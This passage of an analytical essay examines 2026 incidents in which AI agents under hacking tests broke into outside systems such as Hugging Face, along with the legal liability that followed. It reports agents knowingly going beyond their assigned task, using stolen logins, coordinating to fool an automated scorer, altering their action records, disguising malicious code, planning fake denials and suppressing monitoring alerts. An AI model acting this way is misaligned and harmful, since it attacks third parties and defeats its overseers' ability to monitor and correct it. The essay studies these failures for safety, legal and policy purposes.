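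Prosecutors can't charge the agents either. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with long experience of hacking cases, told TechCrunch that an AI agent doesn't count as a person capable of intent. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, but its guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Treating staff as the agents' accomplices wouldn't help, because courts require deliberate participation in the crime, not just negligence, according to Just Security.

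In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a federal appeals court held that when an AI tool visits a website, the user "accesses" the site, not the tool, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) applies the ruling to the labs' break-ins, where it is harder to say who the user is. The lab is the obvious candidate, because it sets the hacking test's task and starts the agents. But a shopper who sends a tool to Amazon has chosen that site, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to attack a practice target, not the service they broke into. Even if OpenAI counts as the user, prosecutors would have to show that it intended the access.

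Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, would be easier to prove than intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite a clause of the CFAA that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They think prosecutors could plausibly call it reckless to run a model that is good at hacking with its safeguards off and a route to the internet. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional, because the clause applies recklessness only to the damage.

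Two earlier cases only partly help prosecutors. They suggest that defendants can be answerable for damage they didn't plan, but in both cases the defendant had planned the access. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In 2021 a court allowed a claim against Porsche to proceed after a remote software update that the company chose to send caused unintended damage to a car.

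Prosecutors would therefore have to argue that someone at OpenAI knew the agents were going to break in somewhere and started them anyway. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. Kajunju thinks that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing".

This argument is stronger against some labs than others. When Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, no lab had yet disclosed such an incident. But OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July after its own agents had gone online without permission and taken over an internal server. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a commentary on the case, adds that the ExploitGym paper of 11 May, co-written by OpenAI employees, had already recorded agents straying from their assignment. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in those tests, but 90 didn't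 count because it had used a different flaw from the one it was given.

That finding should have made OpenAI expect agents to ignore the limits of a task. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected them to attack another company, because an agent can use the wrong flaw without leaving the practice target. OpenAI could also know that agents misbehave in general without knowing that a particular run would end in a break-in. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not seek a charge under the CFAA as the law stands. The legal experts in Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, likewise expect any criminal case to face an extremely high burden.

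President Trump ordered the Justice Department on 2 June to prioritize CFAA cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. The order may lead prosecutors to look at more cases, but it doesn't change what they have to prove in court.

Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend that labs record their reasons whenever they decide to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Such a record helps an honest lab only if the analysis was sound. A memo that describes the danger but approves the test without addressing it would be good evidence for the prosecution.

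US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey is not sure this would help, because such laws are supposed to apply to all technologies alike. Britain's hacking law dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

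There is a good case for a recklessness offence, which would cover managers who tolerate an attack despite a specific warning. A negligence offence would also criminalise people who forgot to check whether a test machine was online. Civil courts are better suited to such mistakes, because they can make a careless company pay damages without sending anyone to prison.

### Who can sue, and for what?

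A civil plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Several kinds of claim, mostly under state law, could fit the 2026 attacks.

| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA civil claim | Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation | A violation of the Act, so usually intentional access | Compensation, court orders |
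| Negligence | Anyone the lab harmed | The lab owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm | Compensation |
| Public nuisance in California | Mainly public officials | Conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a considerable number of people | An order to stop the conduct and repair its effects |
| Unfair competition in California | Public prosecutors, or anyone who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders and restitution; penalties only for public prosecutors |

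The problem of intent also arises in civil suits under the CFAA. The law bars claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim can't sue under it just because a lab built a bad sandbox.

Negligence fits the facts better because Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone wanted the attack. It could argue that a careful lab would have monitored its agents or kept them off a package store the agents had already abused. Its biggest legal obstacle may be that California courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when the defendant injured nobody and damaged no property. Lawyers could argue over whether replaced credentials and rebuilt servers count as damaged property.

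Hugging Face doesn't seem to want to make that argument. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that he did not want to sue OpenAI, although he wants the law to treat such attacks as illegal and hold companies responsible. A company may have good business reasons not to sue an important partner. But if the victim with the clearest losses doesn't sue, OpenAI will pay for them only if it offers to or someone else obtains an order. Smaller victims are even less likely to sue, such as the volunteers who cleaned up DseWiki, who lost mainly their time.

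Two of California's laws avoid this problem because they let others sue. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as an unfair business practice, and the attorney general can sue without having lost anything. The second, public nuisance law, originally covered things like blocked roads and foul smells, but California officials have also used it against manufacturers. Three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million in a case over lead paint in homes. That hazard was already present in many homes, whereas California's case against OpenAI depends more on the danger of future attacks.

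### The states' first moves

On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it had them under control, and told it not to punish whistleblowers. They cited press reports of earlier warning signs, including monitoring systems that had been disconnected during tests and employees who struggled to keep up with the amount of data.

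The attorneys general couldn't stop the tests with a letter, but their demand that OpenAI preserve its records may matter more. They listed 11 kinds of material to keep, including any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations relating to additional safeguards" for tests. Those records could show whether managers had refused a precaution. They warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to keep the records.

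Alabama went further on 24 August, when its attorney general announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) explains that the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The investigation does not itself establish that the company broke them.

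Florida, which also signed the letter, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. On 28 September it asked the court to temporarily block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The original claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But those claims concern harm to ChatGPT's users, so a win for Florida might do little to settle what a lab owes a company that its research agents attack.

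### The nonprofits' lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on a California hacking law that applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer "to be accessed". That last phrase fits a lab better than the CFAA's wording does, because OpenAI clearly helped cause the access by starting the agents. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Willful blindness usually means that someone thought a fact was very likely true and deliberately avoided finding out.

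LASST also uses a state law that took effect in January. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law, which bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI can still argue that the attack was not foreseeable, and the law doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew about the attack.

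LASST first has to show that it is entitled to sue. OpenAI's agents didn't attack LASST, so it argues that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it ruled that a doctors' association could sue an insurer after diverting staff time to deal with one of the insurer's policies. OpenAI could reply that LASST exists to explain AI risks, so the attack gave it more of its ordinary work.

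Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, says the group acted because Hugging Face had not. The suit seeks court orders and legal fees, but no damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. That order alone would change little, because OpenAI would say it has never done so knowingly. LASST also wants the court to ban unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. That ban could cover the decisions that made the attack possible, such as turning off safeguards while giving agents tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

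On 12 November, LASST's lawyers and others filed a broader case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on behalf of four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which goes much further than requiring a secure sandbox. A judge may hesitate to impose that on an entire industry under a law about business practices.

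### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the attack was not an isolated case, citing more than 80 losses of control that it says OpenAI has admitted to.

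The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's services. Ignoring the signs would suggest that OpenAI tolerated an attack, rather than the negligence that missing them would suggest. The state has good reason to leave both possibilities open, since it doesn't have OpenAI's internal records and neither of its main claims requires proof that anyone wanted an attack. OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June supports at least the claim that it missed signs.

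Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI promised the public strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments while breaking its own internal policies. This could be easier to prove than a claim about motive, because a court can compare published promises with what the company did. During the attack on Hugging Face, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. Boone notes that the state also cites a more recent disclosure from early October, in which OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

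The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by "refusing to provide detailed information about the full universe of incidents". In its defence, OpenAI points to its published reports, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. Those reports contain far more than most companies reveal about a security failure, but OpenAI chose what to put in them. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. This may be outsiders' best chance to learn why the run of 27 June continued.

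OpenAI complained to Boone that the state was singling it out for a problem the whole industry shares. Anthropic, Meta and Google models also broke into other companies, and Bonta has not announced similar suits against those labs. A defendant can't usually escape liability just by pointing out that others did the same thing. But if every careful lab had failed to contain its agents, OpenAI could argue that it had met the standard of care at the time. The state could reply that the other labs had been careless too.

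California wants a court order against the practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. No court has yet decided whether the state is entitled to any of this.

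### What $2,500 per violation amounts to

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which is undecided. The table below multiplies $2,500 by several possible counts and compares the results with OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year, or $5.7 million an hour.

| One violation for each … | Number | Penalty | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | 2 minutes |
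| Organisation that OpenAI warned | 100 | $250,000 | Under 3 minutes |
| Agent in the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | 18 minutes |
| Recorded action in that attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | About 7½ hours |

If the court held both defendants responsible for every violation, these sums would double, and the largest would equal about 15 hours of revenue. But $2,500 is the maximum per violation, so a judge could set a lower amount. Each way of counting violations has problems. Counting by agent would treat an agent that only looked for logins the same as one that copied private code, and counting by action would divide a single break-in into many small violations that a court might not want to punish separately.

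The claim that OpenAI misled the public could lead to a much larger penalty. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications, and the penalty came to $302 million. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million users about its safeguards and counted each user as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. The state would have to show which statements were misleading and whom they reached.

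Even the largest penalty in the table would be a weak deterrent. In the earlier invented example of externalities, a $20 million precaution makes an escape nine percentage points less likely. A $42.5 million penalty would make that precaution worth only about $3.8 million more to the lab. The penalty would have to exceed $222 million to justify the precaution on its own, or about 89,000 violations at the maximum rate, even assuming the state always catches the lab.

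An injunction could cost OpenAI far more. If a judge delayed for one month a new product that would have brought in 5% of the company's revenue, OpenAI would lose about $208 million in sales, nearly five times the largest penalty in the table. An order that only required the monitoring OpenAI has already introduced would cost it little at first, but would prevent it from quietly dropping the monitoring when a competitor got ahead.

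### Should a lab pay even if it was careful?

Jack Nelson, a security and legal executive at the software company Ivanti, compared the labs to someone who leaves a pet tiger's cage unlocked, not wanting it to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. The law on tigers is stricter than this comparison suggests, because in much of the United States, someone who keeps a dangerous wild animal has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked. Courts also apply this rule, called strict liability, to activities such as blasting with explosives, which are dangerous however carefully people do them.

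A similar rule for AI would make a lab pay whenever its model broke into someone else's system. The victim would need to show only whose model did it and how much the victim lost. This would help companies like Hugging Face, which can document their own losses but can't find out why a lab's managers ignored an alarm. The lab would also have a reason to look for better precautions than its competitors use, whereas under negligence it may avoid liability once it does what a court considers reasonable.

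The main objection to holding labs liable is that they would test less. Labs use the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face to find out how dangerous a model is before anyone can buy it. If a lab can face large claims for testing a model but not for selling it untested, it will be tempted to skip the test.

The objection is sound if strict liability applies only to tests. Suppose a well-isolated test has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss, an expected loss of $5 million. Suppose it also reveals dangers that the lab can fix, making a $1 billion disaster after release two percentage points less likely. The test prevents $20 million in expected losses, so it is worth running. But if the lab would have to pay only a tenth of the cost of the later disaster, the test saves the lab just $2 million and exposes it to $5 million in expected claims, so the lab will skip it.

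If the lab also had to pay in full when its released model broke in somewhere without being told to, it would run the test. Strict liability should therefore cover a model's unauthorised break-ins before and after release. Attacks that a customer deliberately orders are a harder case, because the customer deserves much of the blame. Lawmakers would also need to protect public testers such as AISI, which finds dangers for everyone's benefit and can't pass the cost on to customers. For instance, they could let victims of AISI's tests claim from a public fund.

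No form of liability helps the victims if the company can't pay. Compulsory insurance, which most drivers have to buy, would guarantee them some money. It could also reward caution before anything goes wrong. In the earlier example, a lab with poor isolation has a 10% chance of causing a $500 million loss, so an insurer would have to charge it at least $50 million. If the lab spent $20 million on better isolation, the chance would fall to 1% and the premium could fall to $5 million, saving the lab $25 million overall even if no model ever escaped.

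This works only if the insurer can tell the two labs apart. Insurers have decades of data on car accidents but only a few months on escaped agents, and a sandbox that was safe with last year's model may not hold the next one. If insurers charged every lab the same, a lab would gain nothing by being careful, and all labs would have less reason to worry about an attack because the insurer would pay. Making each lab pay the first part of any loss would reduce this problem. Insurers would also struggle with a disaster that hit thousands of companies at once, so the law would probably have to cap the amount insured, as it does for nuclear power stations.

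OpenAI could probably pay for the damage from an attack the size of the one on Hugging Face without insurance. A smaller testing contractor might not be able to, so requiring such contractors to buy insurance could do the most good. An insurer considering whether to cover the tests at Irregular would have had a strong financial reason to ask for proof that the machines were offline.

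## Were these misaligned models or badly secured tests?

Proof that the machines were offline would have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests, but it would not have shown how the models behave online. People who followed the attacks of 2026 disagree about which of these matters more. Some see a security failure, because testers told models to hack, switched off the filters and left a way out of the sandbox. Others see an alignment failure, because a model that respected its developer's wishes would have stayed within the task even with a way out. Better sandboxes will fix the problem if only the tests were at fault, but labs also have to change how they train models if the models were at fault too.

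### The case against the testers

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes several security executives who blame the test environments. Aviv Nahum of Above Security saw "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio argued that when safety testing depends entirely on the environment containing the model, the vulnerability is the environment, not the model. Security executives may be inclined to see a security problem, but plenty of facts support them. Irregular said that no model had escaped a sandbox in its tests, because the machines were already online. Axios reported that in June, on-call staff at OpenAI decided that a flagged run did not need to stop. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters, so Willison, commenting on AISI's report, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

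The argument is strongest for hacking exercises, where the model is supposed to attack something. Breaking into a real server takes the same steps as breaking into a mock-up of it. If a firm hires someone to test the locks at an address but gives them the wrong house number, the firm is mostly to blame for the broken lock.

But switching off a model's filters does not change the tendencies it learned in training, which might still restrain it. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger filters. In the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its hacking filters, but Wijk and colleagues point out that it was not a "helpful-only" model, one trained to go along with any request. As they understand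 it, the research model that did most of the hacking wasn't one either, and OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares AI models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. He writes that "goals are always underspecified" because whoever sets a task can't list everything the model must not do. OpenAI wanted its models to work out attacks, but in his view they set out to steal the answers because they didn't understand the difference.

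Schneier wrote this before the outside inquiry published its findings, which contradict the last step of his argument. The instructions limited each agent to the flaw it had been given. They didn't explicitly forbid attacking Hugging Face, but agents correctly inferred that it was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An underspecified goal can cause a model to misread its instructions, but it doesn't explain why a model that understood them would act against them.

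### What the agents wrote in their reasoning

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model check a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they were, and the investigators found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

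Ethical doubts sometimes changed what agents did, but rarely kept them from taking part. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to use the key that way because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen logins. Another found email credentials on a machine the agents had taken over, and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents to approve or veto the email. One vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

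The agents decided against emailing one person but kept attacking a whole company. Perhaps they had learned that certain actions are wrong, such as deceiving people or destroying servers, without learning a general rule to stay within the task. If so, the models had some restraint that the testers had not switched off, but it was too narrow to stop the attack.

Very few agents considered telling a human. One dropped the idea because reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. This was partly due to the set-up, since an agent running alone for days had no obvious person to turn to. But the agents also didn't look for a way to report, according to Wijk and colleagues. A tester could learn more by giving agents a simple way to contact a human and seeing whether they use it.

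The agents' deceptions mostly had narrow aims. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and in the cases the investigators saw, this was always to fool the automatic scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. In one of the clearer exceptions, an agent described a malicious code change as temporary network diagnostics.

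Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what determines its actions. It is more credible than usual here because the investigators searched for agents that planned to falsify their own reasoning and found none. One agent also wondered whether its thoughts were being logged, and agents that don't expect the scorer to read their reasoning have little reason to make it misleading. The searches relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, though, and could have missed subtler cases.

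AISI's tests produced the most direct attempt at a cover-up. Mythos 5 denied that its code was malware and, according to a summary of its reasoning, planned to wait a few minutes before backing up the denial from an invented account, so that the support would look independent. It also left the next AI agent a false notice that the change had already been approved.

But AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it thought they were characters in the exercise, lying to them was part of a simulated attack. The episode is therefore better evidence of how well Mythos 5 can deceive than of how willing it is to deceive people it believes are real. Even so, a human tester who wasn't sure whether the people were real would be expected to stop and ask.

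The security explanation works less well for tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The OpenAI agent that tried to get online through the package store in May only had to fill in a spreadsheet. OpenAI had mistakenly left it without the connection it needed, but an office worker whose Wi-Fi was down would normally tell someone before trying to break through the company's firewall.

### Cases that point to one explanation or the other

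Anthropic's models had an excuse that OpenAI's agents lacked, because Anthropic had wrongly told them that they were offline in a simulation. A model that believes its developer and attacks what looks like a fictional company has made an honest mistake. But the excuse no longer applies once the model works out that it is not in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after that point, whereas Anthropic's internal research model, which had been told the same thing, stopped.

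Gemini also stopped each time it recognised a real company, according to Google. That makes its three break-ins almost purely a failure of the test, but they also show that good behaviour can't replace a sandbox, because Gemini had already broken in by the time it stopped. How much damage such a model does depends on how quickly it recognises its mistake, which is a matter of ability as well as alignment.

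The Medicare portal case is nearly the opposite. The agent was allowed online, so no sandbox failed, although better monitoring might have stopped the agent.

| Case | What people got wrong | What the model recognised | What it did | What explains it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: three companies | Test machines were online | That the companies were real, after getting in | Stopped | Security |
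| Claude Opus 4.7: one company | Test machines were online; the model was told otherwise | That the company was real | Continued | Both |
| Mythos 5: GitHub users | Open internet, no clear rules for using it | Uncertain | Tried to hide the attack | Both, with doubt about the model's part |
| OpenAI's agents: Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, a shared package store, no monitor | That the attack was outside the task | Over 90% of those active on the board joined | Both |
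| OpenAI's agent: Medicare portal | No monitor able to stop it reliably | Unknown | Bypassed restrictions | Mainly the model |

### The same kind of sandbox with different models

The cases in the table differ in too many ways to show how much each model contributed. Testing several models in the same kind of sandbox is more informative.

Anthropic did this with a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate for Mythos 5.2 was 92% lower than for Mythos 5, but the three models should have had similar rates if a hole in the sandbox were enough to explain an escape.

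A lack of skill probably doesn't explain why Mythos 5.2 stayed inside the sandbox. In another of Anthropic's tests, it found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 got roughly twice the results of Mythos 5.1 when searching for flaws. Finding a flaw is different from escaping through one, but a model that is better at hacking is unlikely to have more trouble escaping a weakened sandbox.

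A model can apparently be very willing to carry out requested attacks and still mostly respect the limits of its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests of agents without the extra safeguards that protect Anthropic's products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in those tests, yet it rarely reached outside the weakened sandbox. This is evidence against another excuse, that a model willing to help with hacking is bound to go beyond its assigned target.

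The attack on Hugging Face allows a rougher comparison of the same kind, because two models used the same message board. The transcripts that mention the board's address came from 1,074 agents running on the research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about 95% ran on the research model and 5% on Sol. So around 62% of the research model's agents (665 of 1,074) and 29% of Sol's (35 of 122) took part. The research model may have been more inclined to join, but this is weak evidence, because Sol's agents may have had smaller budgets and finished before the attack grew.

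Anthropic's figures are also limited evidence, because reaching for a file outside a sandbox is much less serious than breaking into a company. Nor do they show why the rate fell. After July, Anthropic had good reason to train its models against this behaviour. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the topics of the Mythos 5.2 system card, which include the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, as Mythos 5 had done on PyPI. A model that has practised on situations similar to a test can do well in it and still behave badly in unfamiliar situations. The behaviour also hadn't disappeared by Mythos 5.1, which an outside tester saw exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as a low-severity incident.

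### What if the model knew it was a test?

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's own test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure is too low.

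Any underestimate would be largest if Mythos 5.2 never reached outside the sandbox when it suspected a test, because all its misbehaviour would then have come from the remaining scenarios.

| Share of scenarios in which it suspected a test | Rate of misbehaviour in the others |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 92% | About 39%, the same as Mythos 5 |

For suspicion to explain the whole improvement, the model would have to have suspected a test in about 92% of the scenarios. AISI's figure of 96% is higher, so the numbers alone don't rule this out. But AISI used a different test, and a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Mythos 5 may also have suspected a test in some scenarios, and it still reached outside in 39% overall. The model most likely did improve, but the 3.1% figure doesn't show by how much.

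Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that believes everything around it is simulated has little reason to worry about the companies it attacks. If it assumes most unusual situations are tests, it might be careful when its honesty seems to be under test but reckless when the test seems to be about hacking. Telling a model that nothing in an exercise is real is therefore risky, because the model may still believe it when its actions reach someone else's server.

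Evidence from ordinary use would help, since a model has less reason to think someone is testing it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. But ordinary users seldom give a model an impossible hacking task and leave it alone for days, so this is little evidence of how a model behaves under the conditions that led to the attacks.

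### Do words such as "conspire" mislead?

Many accounts of the attacks describe the agents in human terms, as having conspired, sacrificed themselves and gone rogue. One commenter on Schneier's essay objected that the models weren't thinking at all, that they did what their training had made likely, and that everything else is a story people added afterwards.

The complaint about the word "conspire" is partly right. The word suggests a secret agreement to do wrong, but the first message board grew out of scattered notes, and no agent seems to have planned it. Someone looking for a plot in any single transcript from those first days would probably have missed what was happening.

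By July the agents were dividing up work, issuing assignments and respecting one another's vetoes, and many of them were openly trying to trick the scorer. It is accurate to say that they coordinated to cheat, and anyone with the records can check this by counting the assignments. The evidence doesn't support saying that they conspired against their developers, because they rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

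The agents' own vocabulary does little to settle whether the models were misaligned or the tests were badly secured. They called themselves a "collective" and spoke of "permadeath" when an experiment might ruin their own run. Models learn to write from human texts, so such words don't show that an agent feared anything. But the words did help predict what some agents would do. Several that wrote about helping their peers then gave up their own chance of passing. A mechanical term like "malfunction" is also misleading, because it suggests a random fault, whereas the agents looked for new routes when people closed the old ones.

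Describing a model in human terms need not shift blame from the company to the model if the writer also says what the company did. For example, "OpenAI left its agents unmonitored, and they coordinated to cheat" includes both the company's failure and the agents' behavior.

The dispute about alignment is also partly about wording. A model can be misaligned without rebelling if it pursues an approved goal by means its developer did not want. Nahum rejects "autonomous rebellion", which is a much stronger claim, and the evidence supports him. The agents mostly pursued what the testers had asked for, a captured flag or a passing score. Agents that gave up their own chance in order to help others are a partial exception, though OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate.

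### How far both explanations can be true

OpenAI wrote that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to a news report on its findings. The plan of action in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers both securing its research systems and changing how it trains and audits its models. Anthropic also treated the summer's disclosures as evidence about its models, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low and citing the uncertainty the disclosures had created.

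Two experiments support this view. OpenAI changed the set-up. In its preliminary tests with Codex's instructions and software, attacks outside the task could nearly disappear. Anthropic changed the model and kept the same kind of sandbox. Either change might have prevented most of the attacks, so neither the set-up nor the model can be the whole explanation.

An escape happens only if there is a way out and the model uses it. The next table covers 100,000 hypothetical test runs. Its numbers are invented except for the two rates from Anthropic's test.

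| | A way out in 1% of runs | A way out in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses it 39% of the time | 390 escapes | 39 escapes |
| Model that uses it 3.1% of the time | 31 escapes | 3 escapes |

A tenfold improvement in the sandbox helps about as much as the better model does, and together they cut escapes by more than 99%. Either one alone could have prevented most of the same escapes, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between the model and the sandbox by percentage.

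In real tests, the number of holes depends partly on the model, because a more capable model can find ways out that the testers didn't know about. A low rate is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If 100 agents have access to the same hole and each has an independent 3.1% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 96%. In July, one agent's discovery was enough for hundreds of others to follow. Labs that run tens of thousands of agents at once can't rely on good behaviour alone, even from a model that behaves well nearly every time.

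The security failures also helped cause the misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A model's habit of doing so therefore doesn't excuse the lab that trained it. Poor security shifts part of the responsibility outside the lab only where someone else ran the machines, as Irregular and AISI did.

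## Why treat it as serious if little harm was done?

As far as anyone knows, the attacks of 2026 injured nobody. Most owners of the attacked services had to replace passwords, rebuild servers or delete unwanted posts, and criminals do worse to some company every week. Anyone who considers the attacks serious safety failures therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the damage, and there are several, some much better than others.

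### Strangers bore a risk they never accepted

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something seriously wrong, because other people on the road faced a danger they hadn't agreed to. A similar argument applies to hacking tests. Testing a capable agent puts outside systems at some risk, and the owners of those systems could neither accept nor refuse that risk because they didn't know about the tests. The moral premise is that nobody may put strangers at serious risk for their own purposes without taking reasonable care. If a lab didn't take reasonable care, it wronged these owners as soon as the test began, including those whose systems no agent touched.

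In Stuff South Africa (2026), a University of Sydney lecturer calls such tests "high-risk operations in themselves" and objects that the public has no say in how much risk is acceptable.

Even a careful driver endangers pedestrians without asking them, and if every small risk required consent, nobody could leave the house. The risk from a single test run also looks small. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But at that rate, a lab that starts 50,000 runs should expect about two break-ins.

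Careful driving is acceptable partly because drivers are licensed and insured, and because the pedestrians they put at risk may drive too. Neither reason applies to AI labs' hacking tests, and the volunteers who look after DseWiki will never run such a test on OpenAI.

A lab could reply that hacking tests benefit the owners by helping defenders prepare. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, also help defenders prepare, but they get written permission first. The argument against the labs is sound, but it applies only to careless tests. It is also weaker where the worst likely result was an unwanted edit on a wiki.

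### Training can reward the next attack

This argument has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high score more likely.
2. Some of the agents' intrusions earned a high score during training.
3. The habit carries over to other tasks and to models that the lab builds later.

The first premise describes how the method works. Good evidence supports the second. OpenAI found cases in which training rewarded agents for breaking out of the bounds of a task, and it lists going online through Artifactory among the habits the research model developed during training.

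The argument applies to May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face, when agents used the message board and the unauthorised internet connection during training. The attack itself taught the models nothing, because it took place during an evaluation, which doesn't change the model. OpenAI also points out that the agents did it all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

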